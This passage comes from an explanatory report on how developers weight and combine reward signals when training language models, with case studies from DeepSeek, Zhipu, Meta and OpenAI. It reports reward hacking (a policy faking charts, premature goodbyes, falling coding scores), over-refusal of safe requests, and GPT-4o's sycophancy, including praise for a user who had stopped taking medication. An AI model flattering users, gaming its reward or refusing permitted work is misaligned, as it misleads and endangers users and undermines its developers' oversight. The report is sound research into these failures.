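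Mu and colleagues assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed on which requests the model should refuse and how, and they treat the design of such policies as outside the scope of their work. But such a policy doesn't specify how many over-refusals are acceptable to prevent one unsafe reply. The researchers set that balance in their experiments through the loss for fitting the rule weights, the mix of training prompts and the F1 score.

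Rame and colleagues argue that fixing the trade-off before training shifts responsibility to engineers and makes the decision less transparent. With averaged models, users could choose the balance themselves. That works well for tone or length, but a user who wants malware would set the safety weight to zero. Rame and colleagues accept that personalization needs limits, so someone other than the user still has to set them.

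Researchers often publish their mixture weights but less often explain what tradeoff between harms and refusals the weights are meant to represent. Bai and colleagues did not state a weight between helpfulness and harmlessness. Publishing the two rates separately, as Mu and colleagues did, at least lets readers apply their own value of k.

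## Giving each signal its own prompts and training stages

Developers can avoid setting mixture weights by giving each signal its own prompts or training stage. Each signal's influence then depends largely on how many prompts or training steps it gets.

### How a share of prompts works as a weight

Suppose that a fraction p_k of the prompts goes to reward r_k. Averaged over all prompts, the policy then maximizes

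Σ p_k × (average of r_k on its own prompts)

This is a weighted sum in which each reward's weight is its share of the prompts. Doubling a reward's share relative to the others changes the balance as much as doubling the reward itself.

With GRPO, the rewards don't need a common scale, because the algorithm gives each prompt's advantages a similar overall size. The exception is a group in which every response gets the same score. Such a group has no effect on the update, and it is much more common with a yes-or-no check than with a reward model.

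This can shift the balance far from the stated shares. Suppose a mixture has 60% mathematics problems and 40% open-ended requests, with 16 responses per prompt. If the policy solves each problem 95% of the time, all 16 responses are correct for 44% of the problems. Mathematics then supplies only 46% of the prompts that affect the update. At a success rate of 99%, it supplies 18%. The open-ended requests almost always affect the update, because a reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score.

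*GLM-4.5* (2025), a report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on the model of that name, describes one way to keep the checked problems useful. In tests on a smaller model, the researchers switched partway through training to problems that the policy had failed in all 8 attempts but solved at least once in 512. Accuracy on AIME kept rising after the switch, but it leveled off in a run that stayed with moderately difficult problems.

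DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, divided the prompts for DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) by type. Rules scored the answers they could check, and a reward model scored the rest. More recent systems make finer divisions. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), programs check logic, code and instruction following, while language models check answers to science and mathematics problems. In a test over 450 training steps, these model checkers did 2.0% better on average than a standard program for comparing mathematical answers. For tasks without a checkable answer, another language model compares each response with a fixed reference response.

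*AgentOmnia* (2026), on training AI agents, automates the choice of signal for each task. Software reads the task's labels and sends the agent's work to a rule checker, a rubric grader or both. It converts every result to 0 or 1, so neither signal has a larger range. If a rule check crashes, a language model judges the work instead, so a software fault can replace a rule-based reward with AI feedback without any change in the recipe.

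### General reinforcement learning in GLM-4.5

Zhipu first trained separate specialists for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, then fine-tuned a single model on their outputs. The report describes general reinforcement learning as a combination of rules, human feedback and AI feedback. This reinforcement learning has four parts, each with its own prompts.

| Part | Prompts | Source of the reward |
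|---|---|---|
| Holistic | About 5,000, balanced across 139 narrow categories | A reward model trained on human comparisons, and a language model with rubrics |
| Instruction following | Difficult instructions covering 151 types of constraint | Program-checked rules, a reward model and a critique model |
| Function calling | Tasks with a known correct software call at each step | A program that compares the calls |
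| Pathology | Requests likely to trigger faults such as repetition | Penalties for those faults |

For the holistic part, annotators compared responses on several qualities, including safety, factual accuracy and how well each response followed instructions. The language model used different rubrics depending on whether the prompt had a known correct answer. The researchers say that merging human and AI feedback makes the reward more reliable, but they don't say how they merged the scores. They also don't say how they combined the three signals for instruction following. So although Zhipu divided its prompts, at least two of the four parts still needed a rule for combining scores on the same response.

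The evidence for the instruction-following mixture is a training curve. Over roughly 1,000 steps, scores on a separate benchmark rose along with the reward, and the researchers saw no clear sign of reward hacking. They credit the combination of signals. But they trained this part without the other general tasks and show no run with only one of the three signals, so it is unclear which signal mattered or whether the result holds in the full mixture.

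The function-calling reward is much stricter. A response earns 1 point if its call has the right format and matches the correct call in every field, and 0 otherwise. Zhipu added these single-step tasks to the general mixture because their responses were similar in length to those for the other tasks and the policy learned them at a similar pace. For longer tasks with several rounds of calls, Zhipu trained separate specialists and then fine-tuned the main model on their outputs.

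The pathology part shows most clearly how choosing prompts can replace setting a weight. Faults such as mixing languages or repeating text often occurred in less than 1% of responses. If a fault appears in 0.5% of responses, a group of 16 has only an 8% chance of containing one. In the other 92% of groups, the penalty never applies, so making it larger doesn't change the update. Zhipu therefore collected prompts that were likely to trigger these faults. If a prompt triggers a fault 30% of the time, nearly every group contains an example.

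### DeepSeek-R1 and preferences in the last 400 steps

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025, later revised) divides the signals by training stage as well as by prompt. It describes a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. For reasoning problems, the researchers used only rules that a program can check, because they had found that policies learned to exploit reward models during long training runs.

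The training had four steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. Run reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards.
3. Fine-tune the base model again, on about 800,000 examples that include correct solutions from the previous step.
4. Run a second stage of reinforcement learning with both rules and reward models.

The last stage took 1,700 training steps. The researchers used the general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because, they say, more steps with those rewards could lead to reward hacking.

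DeepSeek writes the reward in this stage as the sum of a reasoning term, a general term and a language term, but each prompt gets only one of the first two. A mathematics problem gets a rule-based score, while a general prompt belongs to either a helpfulness or a safety dataset and gets the score of the corresponding reward model. Only the smaller format and language terms are added to another score on the same response.

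The helpfulness labels are AI feedback, although the paper describes these reward models as capturing human preferences. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of responses four times, with the order randomized, and the researchers kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough difference. They also matched the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses across the dataset. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety model scores the reasoning as well.

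Dataset size is a poor guide to share of training here. DeepSeek lists 66,000 general prompts and 80,000 reasoning problems, but most of the general prompts may never have been used. The first reinforcement learning stage used 32 prompts per step, and the second kept most of its settings. If it kept this one, the last 400 steps used only 12,800 prompts, less than a fifth of the general set. Some of those were reasoning problems, though the paper doesn't state the proportion.

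DeepSeek also includes a chart of the problem it was trying to prevent. During training with the helpfulness reward model, the reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls. The text gives no figures for the decline. DeepSeek attributes it to biases in the reward model, which the policy learns to satisfy at the expense of complex reasoning. The reward model was supposed to score only general requests, so keeping it away from programming problems did not protect programming ability.

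The table shows how the model changed during training. R1-Zero is a separate model that DeepSeek trained with rule-based rewards alone. ArenaHard, like AlpacaEval, uses a language model to compare answers to open-ended requests.

| Version | Latest training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard | Codeforces rating | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Rule-based rewards only | 24.7 | 53.6 | 1444 | 77.9 |
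| Dev1 | First fine-tuning | 50.1 | 77.0 | 1534 | 59.0 |
| Dev2 | Rule-based rewards | 55.8 | 73.2 | 1687 | 74.0 |
| Dev3 | Second fine-tuning | 62.1 | 75.6 | 1746 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Rules, with preferences at the end | 87.6 | 92.3 | 2029 | 79.8 |

The last stage raised the two preference benchmarks by 25.5 and 16.7 points without lowering the scores for programming or mathematics. This supports adding a short preference phase after long training on checkable problems. But we can't attribute the whole gain to the 400 preference steps, because the final version also had 1,300 steps of rule-based training that Dev3 lacked. The preference scores may also overstate the improvement. DeepSeek labeled its helpfulness pairs using ArenaHard's judging format, so the policy had trained towards a standard very close to the benchmark's.

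R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency declined steadily without this reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek kept it because readers prefer reasoning they can follow.

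Alibaba's Qwen3, released later in 2025, was trained in a similar order. Its technical report describes a stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with checkable answers, and a later general stage that combines rules with scores from models, including a reward model trained on human preferences.

### Changing the mix of safety prompts

These reports describe the mixtures their developers chose, but not what would have happened with others. In their work on Rule Based Rewards, Mu and colleagues varied the mix of prompts and kept everything else fixed. They used the medium-sized policy and tested three changes:

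- **More safety prompts overall.** The policy became safer and refused slightly more safe requests. The style of its refusals improved most.
- **More prompts that call for refusal, relative to safe ones.** Safety rose and over-refusal rose with it.
- **More prompts about self-harm that call for a gentle refusal.** The researchers raised their number from about a quarter of the number of safe prompts to roughly the same number. The style of these replies improved, with no harm to the other safety measures.

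The researchers plot these results without printing the values, so only the directions are certain.

The ratio of prompt types matters most when the policy can't distinguish between them. Suppose 40% of a group of ambiguous requests call for refusal when the training set is evenly balanced. If right and wrong decisions count equally on both sides, answering is the better choice. Doubling the number of prompts that call for refusal raises that 40% to 57%, which makes refusing the better choice for the same requests. The policy's behavior on clear cases needn't change. Self-harm requests are fairly easy to distinguish from the others, which may be why adding more of them had no visible downside.

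A stated ratio can also differ from the one the reward enforces. People labeled 2,679 training prompts as safe and the same number as calling for a hard refusal. But the automatic labeler that chose which rules to apply marked 2,855 prompts as safe and 2,537 for refusal. In effect, the rules rewarded answering on 53% of these prompts instead of 50%. The researchers knew about the disagreement but left the prompts unchanged so that every run had the same mix.

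The ratio between refusing and answering matters less if the reward isn't based on a choice between the two. OpenAI's later safe-completion training scores the content of the reply instead, but the mix of prompts still determines how often the policy trains on risky requests.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Technical reports from 2026 show no standard arrangement. The simplest uses only one kind of signal. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program can check responses for correctness on every prompt used in that model's reinforcement learning, so its developers trained no reward model. They were concerned that noise from a reward model could dominate the updates.

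*Rufus-Air* (2026) trains on preferences in a separate stage from reasoning and coding. The reward comes from a public model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The researchers took prompts from Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons but did not train on its preference labels. *GLM-5* (2026) describes Zhipu's successor to GLM-4.5, which combines rules with two kinds of reward model. One kind is a language model that writes out its evaluation. According to the report, this kind is harder to exploit, but its scores vary more. Zhipu also includes human-written responses to guide the model's style.

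The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training that mixes instruction following, human preferences and agent tasks in every stage, instead of giving each its own stage. Later stages add safety. Programs check explicit constraints such as length and format, while language models judge most of the rest. The training used about 100,000 prompts in total.

Two other reports give numerical weights for adding scores. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions, and *CogEvol* (2026) describes a system that generates teaching materials such as slides.

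| Report | Signals | Where they meet | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Program and model checks, a comparison model, rubric graders | Separate prompts | – |
| *GLM-5* | Rules, two kinds of reward model, human-written responses | One general stage, with signals that vary by task | – |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | Program checks only | Nothing to combine | None needed |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Rubric grader, program checks | Reward formula | 9 to 1 |
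| *AgentOmnia* | Rule checks, rubric graders | Separate tasks, sometimes combined | – |
| *CogEvol*, for slides | Grader that views the slide, program-checked layout rules | Reward formula | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| *A.X K2 Technical Report* | Program checks, language model judges | Separate prompts, mixed in every stage | – |
| *Rufus-Air* | Reasoning and coding rewards, a reward model | Separate stages | – |

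A dash means only that no weight is confirmed, not that the developer withheld one. Both confirmed sets of weights are for specialist systems, not general assistants.

A signal's influence depends on how much its scores vary between responses, as well as on its published weight. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a grader rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the developers multiply the average by 5. A program check gives 0 or 25. If the 9-to-1 ratio in the grader's favor applies to these scores, one extra point in the average rating adds 4.5 to the reward, and passing the check adds 2.5. If half the responses in a group pass the check and their average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.28 points, each signal contributes a standard deviation of about 1.25 to the reward. Their effective weights are then about equal, despite the 9-to-1 ratio.

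The slide generator had the reverse problem. Its rules had a weight of 0.4, but a coordinate conversion bug left them with too little signal to constrain the layout until the developers fixed it. They rewrote the rules five times, each time because the policy had learned to exploit the previous version. At one point it imitated charts with styled text, which let it avoid the rules for real charts.

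Zhipu reports how many holistic prompts it used for GLM-4.5, but not how it divided the training steps among the four parts. DeepSeek reports how many steps used preference rewards, but not what share of the prompts in those steps were general. Without these figures, outside researchers can reproduce the structure of either recipe but not the balance between its signals.

### Training on one kind of prompt changes the others

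The experiments suggest that the policy doesn't learn separate behavior for each kind of prompt, so separate prompts don't isolate the signals. Training on one kind can improve or worsen behavior on the others.

Mu and colleagues trained a baseline policy on prompts without any unsafe requests, using only a reward model for helpfulness, and its safety still improved. For the medium-sized policy, the share of replies without unsafe content rose from 71.1% to 84.9%, while the share of safe requests it answered fell from 97.3% to 95.6%. (These figures come from an appendix table whose headings appear to be swapped.) The researchers suggest that the helpfulness data taught the policy to be polite, and that politeness goes along with safety.

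Safety training showed little sign of damaging general ability. The large policy trained with rules scored 74.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 75.9% for the helpfulness-only policy. That gap is within the measurement uncertainty, and the differences on three other benchmarks were smaller. Zhipu reports that training agents with reinforcement learning on web search and software engineering also improved general tool use and performance on other coding tasks.

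The A.X K2 team reports the opposite experience. When they trained one capability at a time, the policy often learned to exploit that capability's reward and got worse at behaviors missing from the stage, so they mix several kinds of prompt throughout. DeepSeek's falling Codeforces performance fits the same pattern, but DeepSeek responded by keeping the preference phase short.

Both remedies can help the policy keep abilities such as programming. In a mixed stage, a policy that gets worse at programming immediately loses reward on the programming problems, while a short stage gives the policy less time to drift. A mixed stage seems safer when the developer has reliable checks for the abilities that might suffer. But it also exposes the policy to the weaker reward for longer, and DeepSeek's chart suggests that longer exposure can matter even when that reward covers only general requests.

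Stages also differ in how much of the earlier training they preserve. Mu and colleagues' policy lost its ideal refusal style after reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone, but the share of its replies without unsafe content fell only from 89.7% to 89.2%.

A later training stage can't be relied on to repair the damage from an earlier one. Zhipu tested reinforcement learning in stages that allowed progressively longer responses, starting with a model that could already write very long ones. The early stages with short limits made the model's responses shorter and reduced its performance, and the final stage at full length did not fully restore it. A single stage at full length did better. This experiment varied the length limit and not the reward.

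Dividing the prompts also doesn't suit requests that need two kinds of judgment. A program can check the length of a 100-word eulogy but not its tone. Weng and colleagues trained policies on about 13,000 open-ended prompts, including writing tasks and precise instructions, and compared different sets of signals. On a test of instruction following, combining rubrics with an overall score worked better than either one alone through most of training, and adding program checks improved the results further. The test favors the full combination because a program can check its requirements. Still, sending each of these prompts to a single judge would have left part of the request unrewarded.

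## How conflicting signals show up in a model's behavior

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. The company later wrote that a new reward based on user ratings had probably contributed. Few other public accounts connect a change in a deployed model's behavior to a change in its mix of rewards.

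### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects user reports. In one, the model praised an absurd business idea. In another, a user said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and the model said it was proud of them.

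OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) explains how the company builds such updates. Its researchers test many small training changes separately, then combine them and evaluate the resulting model. The April update included changes involving user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

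OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favor agreeable replies, so the new reward likely amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

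The account doesn't specify what the primary signal measured or give any weights. A Georgetown Law brief says that OpenAI put more weight on user satisfaction, which goes further than OpenAI's statement that it had added a signal. The brief also cites an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects. Some of the sycophancy may therefore have come from those instructions rather than the training.

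Changes to training that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the policy writes a candid reply and a flattering one, and the primary reward scores the candid reply 1 point higher. A user-feedback reward that, after weighting, scores the flattering reply 0.6 points higher still leaves the candid reply ahead overall. But if another change halves the candid reply's lead on the primary reward to 0.5 points, the flattering reply gets the higher total.

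| Version | Candid reply's lead on the primary reward | Lead on user feedback | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | +1.0 | – | +1.0 |
| User feedback added | +1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Other change only | +0.5 | – | +0.5 |
| Both changes | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

With either change alone, training still favors the candid reply. With both, it favors flattery.

A primary reward can also lose influence even when its weight and scores stay the same. If the algorithm divides the total reward by its standard deviation, as GRPO does, adding an uncorrelated signal with the same standard deviation reduces the primary reward's contribution to each update by 29%. OpenAI hasn't said whether its training scales rewards this way.

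### Why the tests missed it

Before release, OpenAI tested the combined model offline in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat performance, and the results generally looked good. It also ran a small A/B test, which compared the reactions of users given the new model with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, but its hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable test results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

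The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward used. If users prefer flattery, a policy that learns to flatter them will do well on both the reward and the test.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's personality.

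### The same kind of reward at three weights

Meta ran an experiment that comes close to testing OpenAI's explanation. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a reply with a heart, called a Love reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, with both rewards based on expert annotators' comparisons, and differed only in the weight on the Love reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

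| Weight on the Love reward | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A reward model scored helpfulness. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the two Love-trained versions. The 28% gain is clear, but the 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

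A new signal can weaken an old one by reducing its share of the total weight. The helpfulness weight stayed at 0.7, but its share fell from 70% to 64% and then to 54%. A developer who looked only at users' reactions would have picked the version with the lowest helpfulness score.

The Love reward also conflicted with safety. Users rarely put a heart on a refusal, so the reward model sometimes penalized appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of its training data, but this helped only slightly. They relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

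### Whether raters favor agreement

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users reward agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in two experiments with 1,604 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, participants read about a dispute in which most people had judged the user to be wrong, along with an AI reply that either sided with the user or did not. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight rounds.

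In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Yet they came away more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Such a reply would count as a success if judged by a rating given straight after the conversation.

The evidence that annotators favor agreement is weaker when they compare replies to other people's questions. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common,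 and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Human comparisons therefore seem to favor agreement only in some situations.

Replacing people with AI feedback may not reduce sycophancy. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write a neutral and a sycophantic version of a reply to each of 100 opinionated questions. Most human raters preferred the sycophantic version for about half the questions, while three commercial language models acting as judges preferred it for about 75% to 85%. The flattery was fairly blatant, with phrases such as "your insightful question", so people might respond differently to subtler agreement.

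Four reward models in the same study chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of the pairs. A reward model can therefore favor sycophancy at the same overall rate as people and still reward it in cases where most people would not.

### When training increases sycophancy

A bias in the reward changes the policy only if the policy sometimes produces the favored behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition for this change. In the simplest case, every reply that agrees with a user's false belief scores g points higher than every reply that corrects it. With a penalty of strength τ for drifting from the starting model, the best policy multiplies that model's odds of agreeing by exp(g/τ), as it would for any score gap of g.

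If g and τ are both 1, a policy that agreed with the false belief 30% of the time will agree 54% of the time, while one that agreed only 1% of the time will agree 2.7% of the time. A model that already rarely accepts the false belief is therefore fairly well protected.

When scores vary within each group, the average of exp(r/τ) among agreeing replies has to exceed the average among correcting replies. This makes rare, very high scores important. Suppose all correcting replies score 1, while 90% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Corrections have the higher average score, 1 against 0.3. But if the policy starts out agreeing 30% of the time, its rate after training depends on the drift penalty:

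| Drift penalty τ | Share of replies that agree after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 26% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 71% |

The same reward reduces sycophancy when training is light but greatly increases it when training is heavy. A short trial run could therefore give a misleadingly good result.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

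The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Increasing the number of replies made the selected reply more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and more likely to correct the user on the others. They had measured the reward gap on a different model's replies, so it predicted this result rather than restating the same scores.

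The paper also conjectures, without testing it, that labels will be more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies, since that person may share the mistaken belief. Thumbs-up ratings are labels of this kind.

### Three patterns to look for

Conflicting signals can lead to at least three patterns of behavior.

| Pattern | Observable sign | Simple check |
|---|---|---|
| One signal dominates | The same kind of reply regardless of what the request deserves | Pair prompts that call for opposite replies |
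| Signals nearly cancel | Different decisions on near-identical prompts | Reword one request many times |
| The policy exploits a weak signal | A phrase or format spreads, even where it makes no sense | Track how often it appears during training |

Uniform flattery or refusal suggests that one signal dominates. The reported GPT-4o replies fit this pattern, since the model gave similar approval to a silly product and a dangerous medical decision. But such reports are a selected sample, and a proper check needs prompts where approval is right as well as ones where it is wrong. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of cases. This error rate is high, but it would be close to 100% for a model that always flattered.

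When the helpfulness and safety rewards nearly cancel, a small change in wording can determine whether the model usually answers or refuses. Suppose the helpfulness reward favors answering a request by 3 points, while the safety reward favors refusing by 2.8 points for one wording and 3.2 for a slightly different one. Answering leads by 0.2 points in the first case and trails by 0.2 in the second. If the policy initially answers both versions 50% of the time and τ is 0.1, after training it answers the first 88% of the time and the second 12%. If τ is 1, the figures are 55% and 45%. When the signals cancel exactly, the reward doesn't push the policy toward either response, so any inconsistency the policy already had remains.

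There is little direct evidence that cancellation between signals makes deployed models behave erratically. The closest result here comes from Shapira and colleagues, whose reward models favored agreement on some factual questions and correction on others of the same type. A policy trained on just one of these reward models might correct one false belief and accept a similar one, so inconsistent behavior alone does not prove that two signals conflict.

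A policy exploits a weak signal when it learns to produce a simple feature that the signal happens to reward. In Meta's data, users often reacted with a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The policy trained with the highest weight on these reactions, the Love reward, learned to say goodbye too early. It said goodbye when one user typed gibberish, and again each time the user typed more. Both versions trained on the Love reward also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

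Padding is another easy way to raise a reply's score. The preference models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested scored a deliberately wordier version of a reply higher about 60% of the time. Meta's researchers had anticipated this and made sure their Love reward had little correlation with length, and the length of replies then changed by at most 2%. That check worked, but the policy exploited a different weakness. Constitutional AI's stock reassurances and DeepSeek's falling programming scores were earlier examples of the same pattern.

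### Setting two values against each other

Developers can also look for conflicts in the documents that guide training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had three language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to present to the board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%. Doing what the user asks conflicts with giving sound business advice.

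The researchers also wrote versions of each request that leaned towards one value or the other. This produced more than 410,000 requests, of which they analyzed a diverse subset of about 300,000. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. One of the twelve, Claude 4 Opus, also wrote a scale for each request, from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it). The researchers used these scales to score every answer. They calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each of the two values, and the larger figure is the request's disagreement score.

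At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. Three language models judged the answers, and an answer was flagged if most of them rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows results for 1,000 requests from each group.

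| Requests | At least one model flagged | All five models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Varied answers can be expected to include at least one that breaks a rule, so the last column is more informative. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. The researchers found contradictions in some cases. For example, the Model Spec tells models to assume good intentions but also to avoid facilitating harm, and a model may be unable to do both when a request has both legitimate and dangerous uses.

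The judges were not very reliable, however. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and one judge flagged 48% while the other two flagged about 36%. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five models were flagged 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough. The researchers attribute most of the judges' disagreements to different interpretations of the document. If a developer used such judges as graders in training, the reward would depend on which judge supplied it.

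Disagreement between models is a good way to find requests worth examining, but it doesn't show which training signal caused the difference. Models differ in size, pretraining data and their developers' aims, and even models that share a specification may have been trained with different rewards. A disagreement score compares different models, so it can't show whether a single model would change its answer if the request were reworded.

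Some differences between models don't come from training. Claude 4 Opus refused biology questions far more often than Claude 4 Sonnet, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a separate safety classifier that Anthropic ran alongside Opus. The classifier blocked a request for a synthetic biology study plan, for example.

Models can also agree when the signals conflict. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. According to the researchers, refusing follows the Model Spec's principle of factual accuracy but violates its instruction to present any point of view on request. If one signal dominates in every model, the models will all behave alike and the disagreement score will be low.

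### Tracing a behavior to a signal

The cheapest way to find the responsible signal is to record every reward separately during training. For a weighted sum, the total advantage of a behavior splits neatly into parts:

total gap = Σ w_k × (average r_k with the behavior − average r_k without it)

Suppose replies with a certain phrase score 0.1 points lower for correctness, the same for safety and 0.4 points higher for style, and all three rewards have a weight of 1. These replies score 0.3 points higher in total because of the style reward. A developer who stores only the total can't see which reward caused the difference.

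OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies after the release of GPT-5.1. References to goblins and similar creatures rose even more with GPT-5.4, and a new analysis found that they were especially common in replies to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy reply therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other replies did.

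OpenAI compared replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same training task that contained neither word. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the replies with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had applied this reward only to prompts with the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of the words rose by nearly the same proportion on prompts without them.

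When replies containing a certain word, such as "goblin", score higher, the reward may be responding to the word itself or to something that accompanies it, such as a playful tone. One can test this by changing only the feature in question and scoring both versions. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite each reply to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. This method requires no further training, but it tests only the reward, not the policy.

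To test how one signal affects the policy, a developer has to remove or reweight it and retrain with everything else unchanged, as Meta did. Ideally the developer repeats this with several random seeds, because two runs of the same recipe can also differ. The developer also has to remove any data that the old policy produced. OpenAI removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples of the word "goblin".

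Comparing saved versions of a model from successive training stages can help identify which stage introduced a behavior. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at every released checkpoint of three training pipelines. But before post-training, only 15% to 48% of the models' responses were coherent and addressed the user's situation, compared with over 90% for most later checkpoints. An apparent rise in sycophancy could therefore partly reflect the model's new ability to give coherent, relevant answers.

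Testing each change in an update separately can miss problems that appear only when the changes are combined, as in the earlier example of the candid and flattering replies. Testing every combination of five changes would take 32 training runs. Training the full update and five more versions, each with one change removed, takes only six. In the earlier example, removing either change makes the candid reply win again, so neither change is the sole cause. The tests must also measure the behavior in question. OpenAI tested its combined update without an evaluation for sycophancy.

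Developers rarely publish such tests for deployed models. Meta published three runs, but the researchers redacted the absolute rates from a comparison of earlier models. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts includes results from a model retrained without the suspect reward. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes for GPT-4o and had not helped outsiders verify them.
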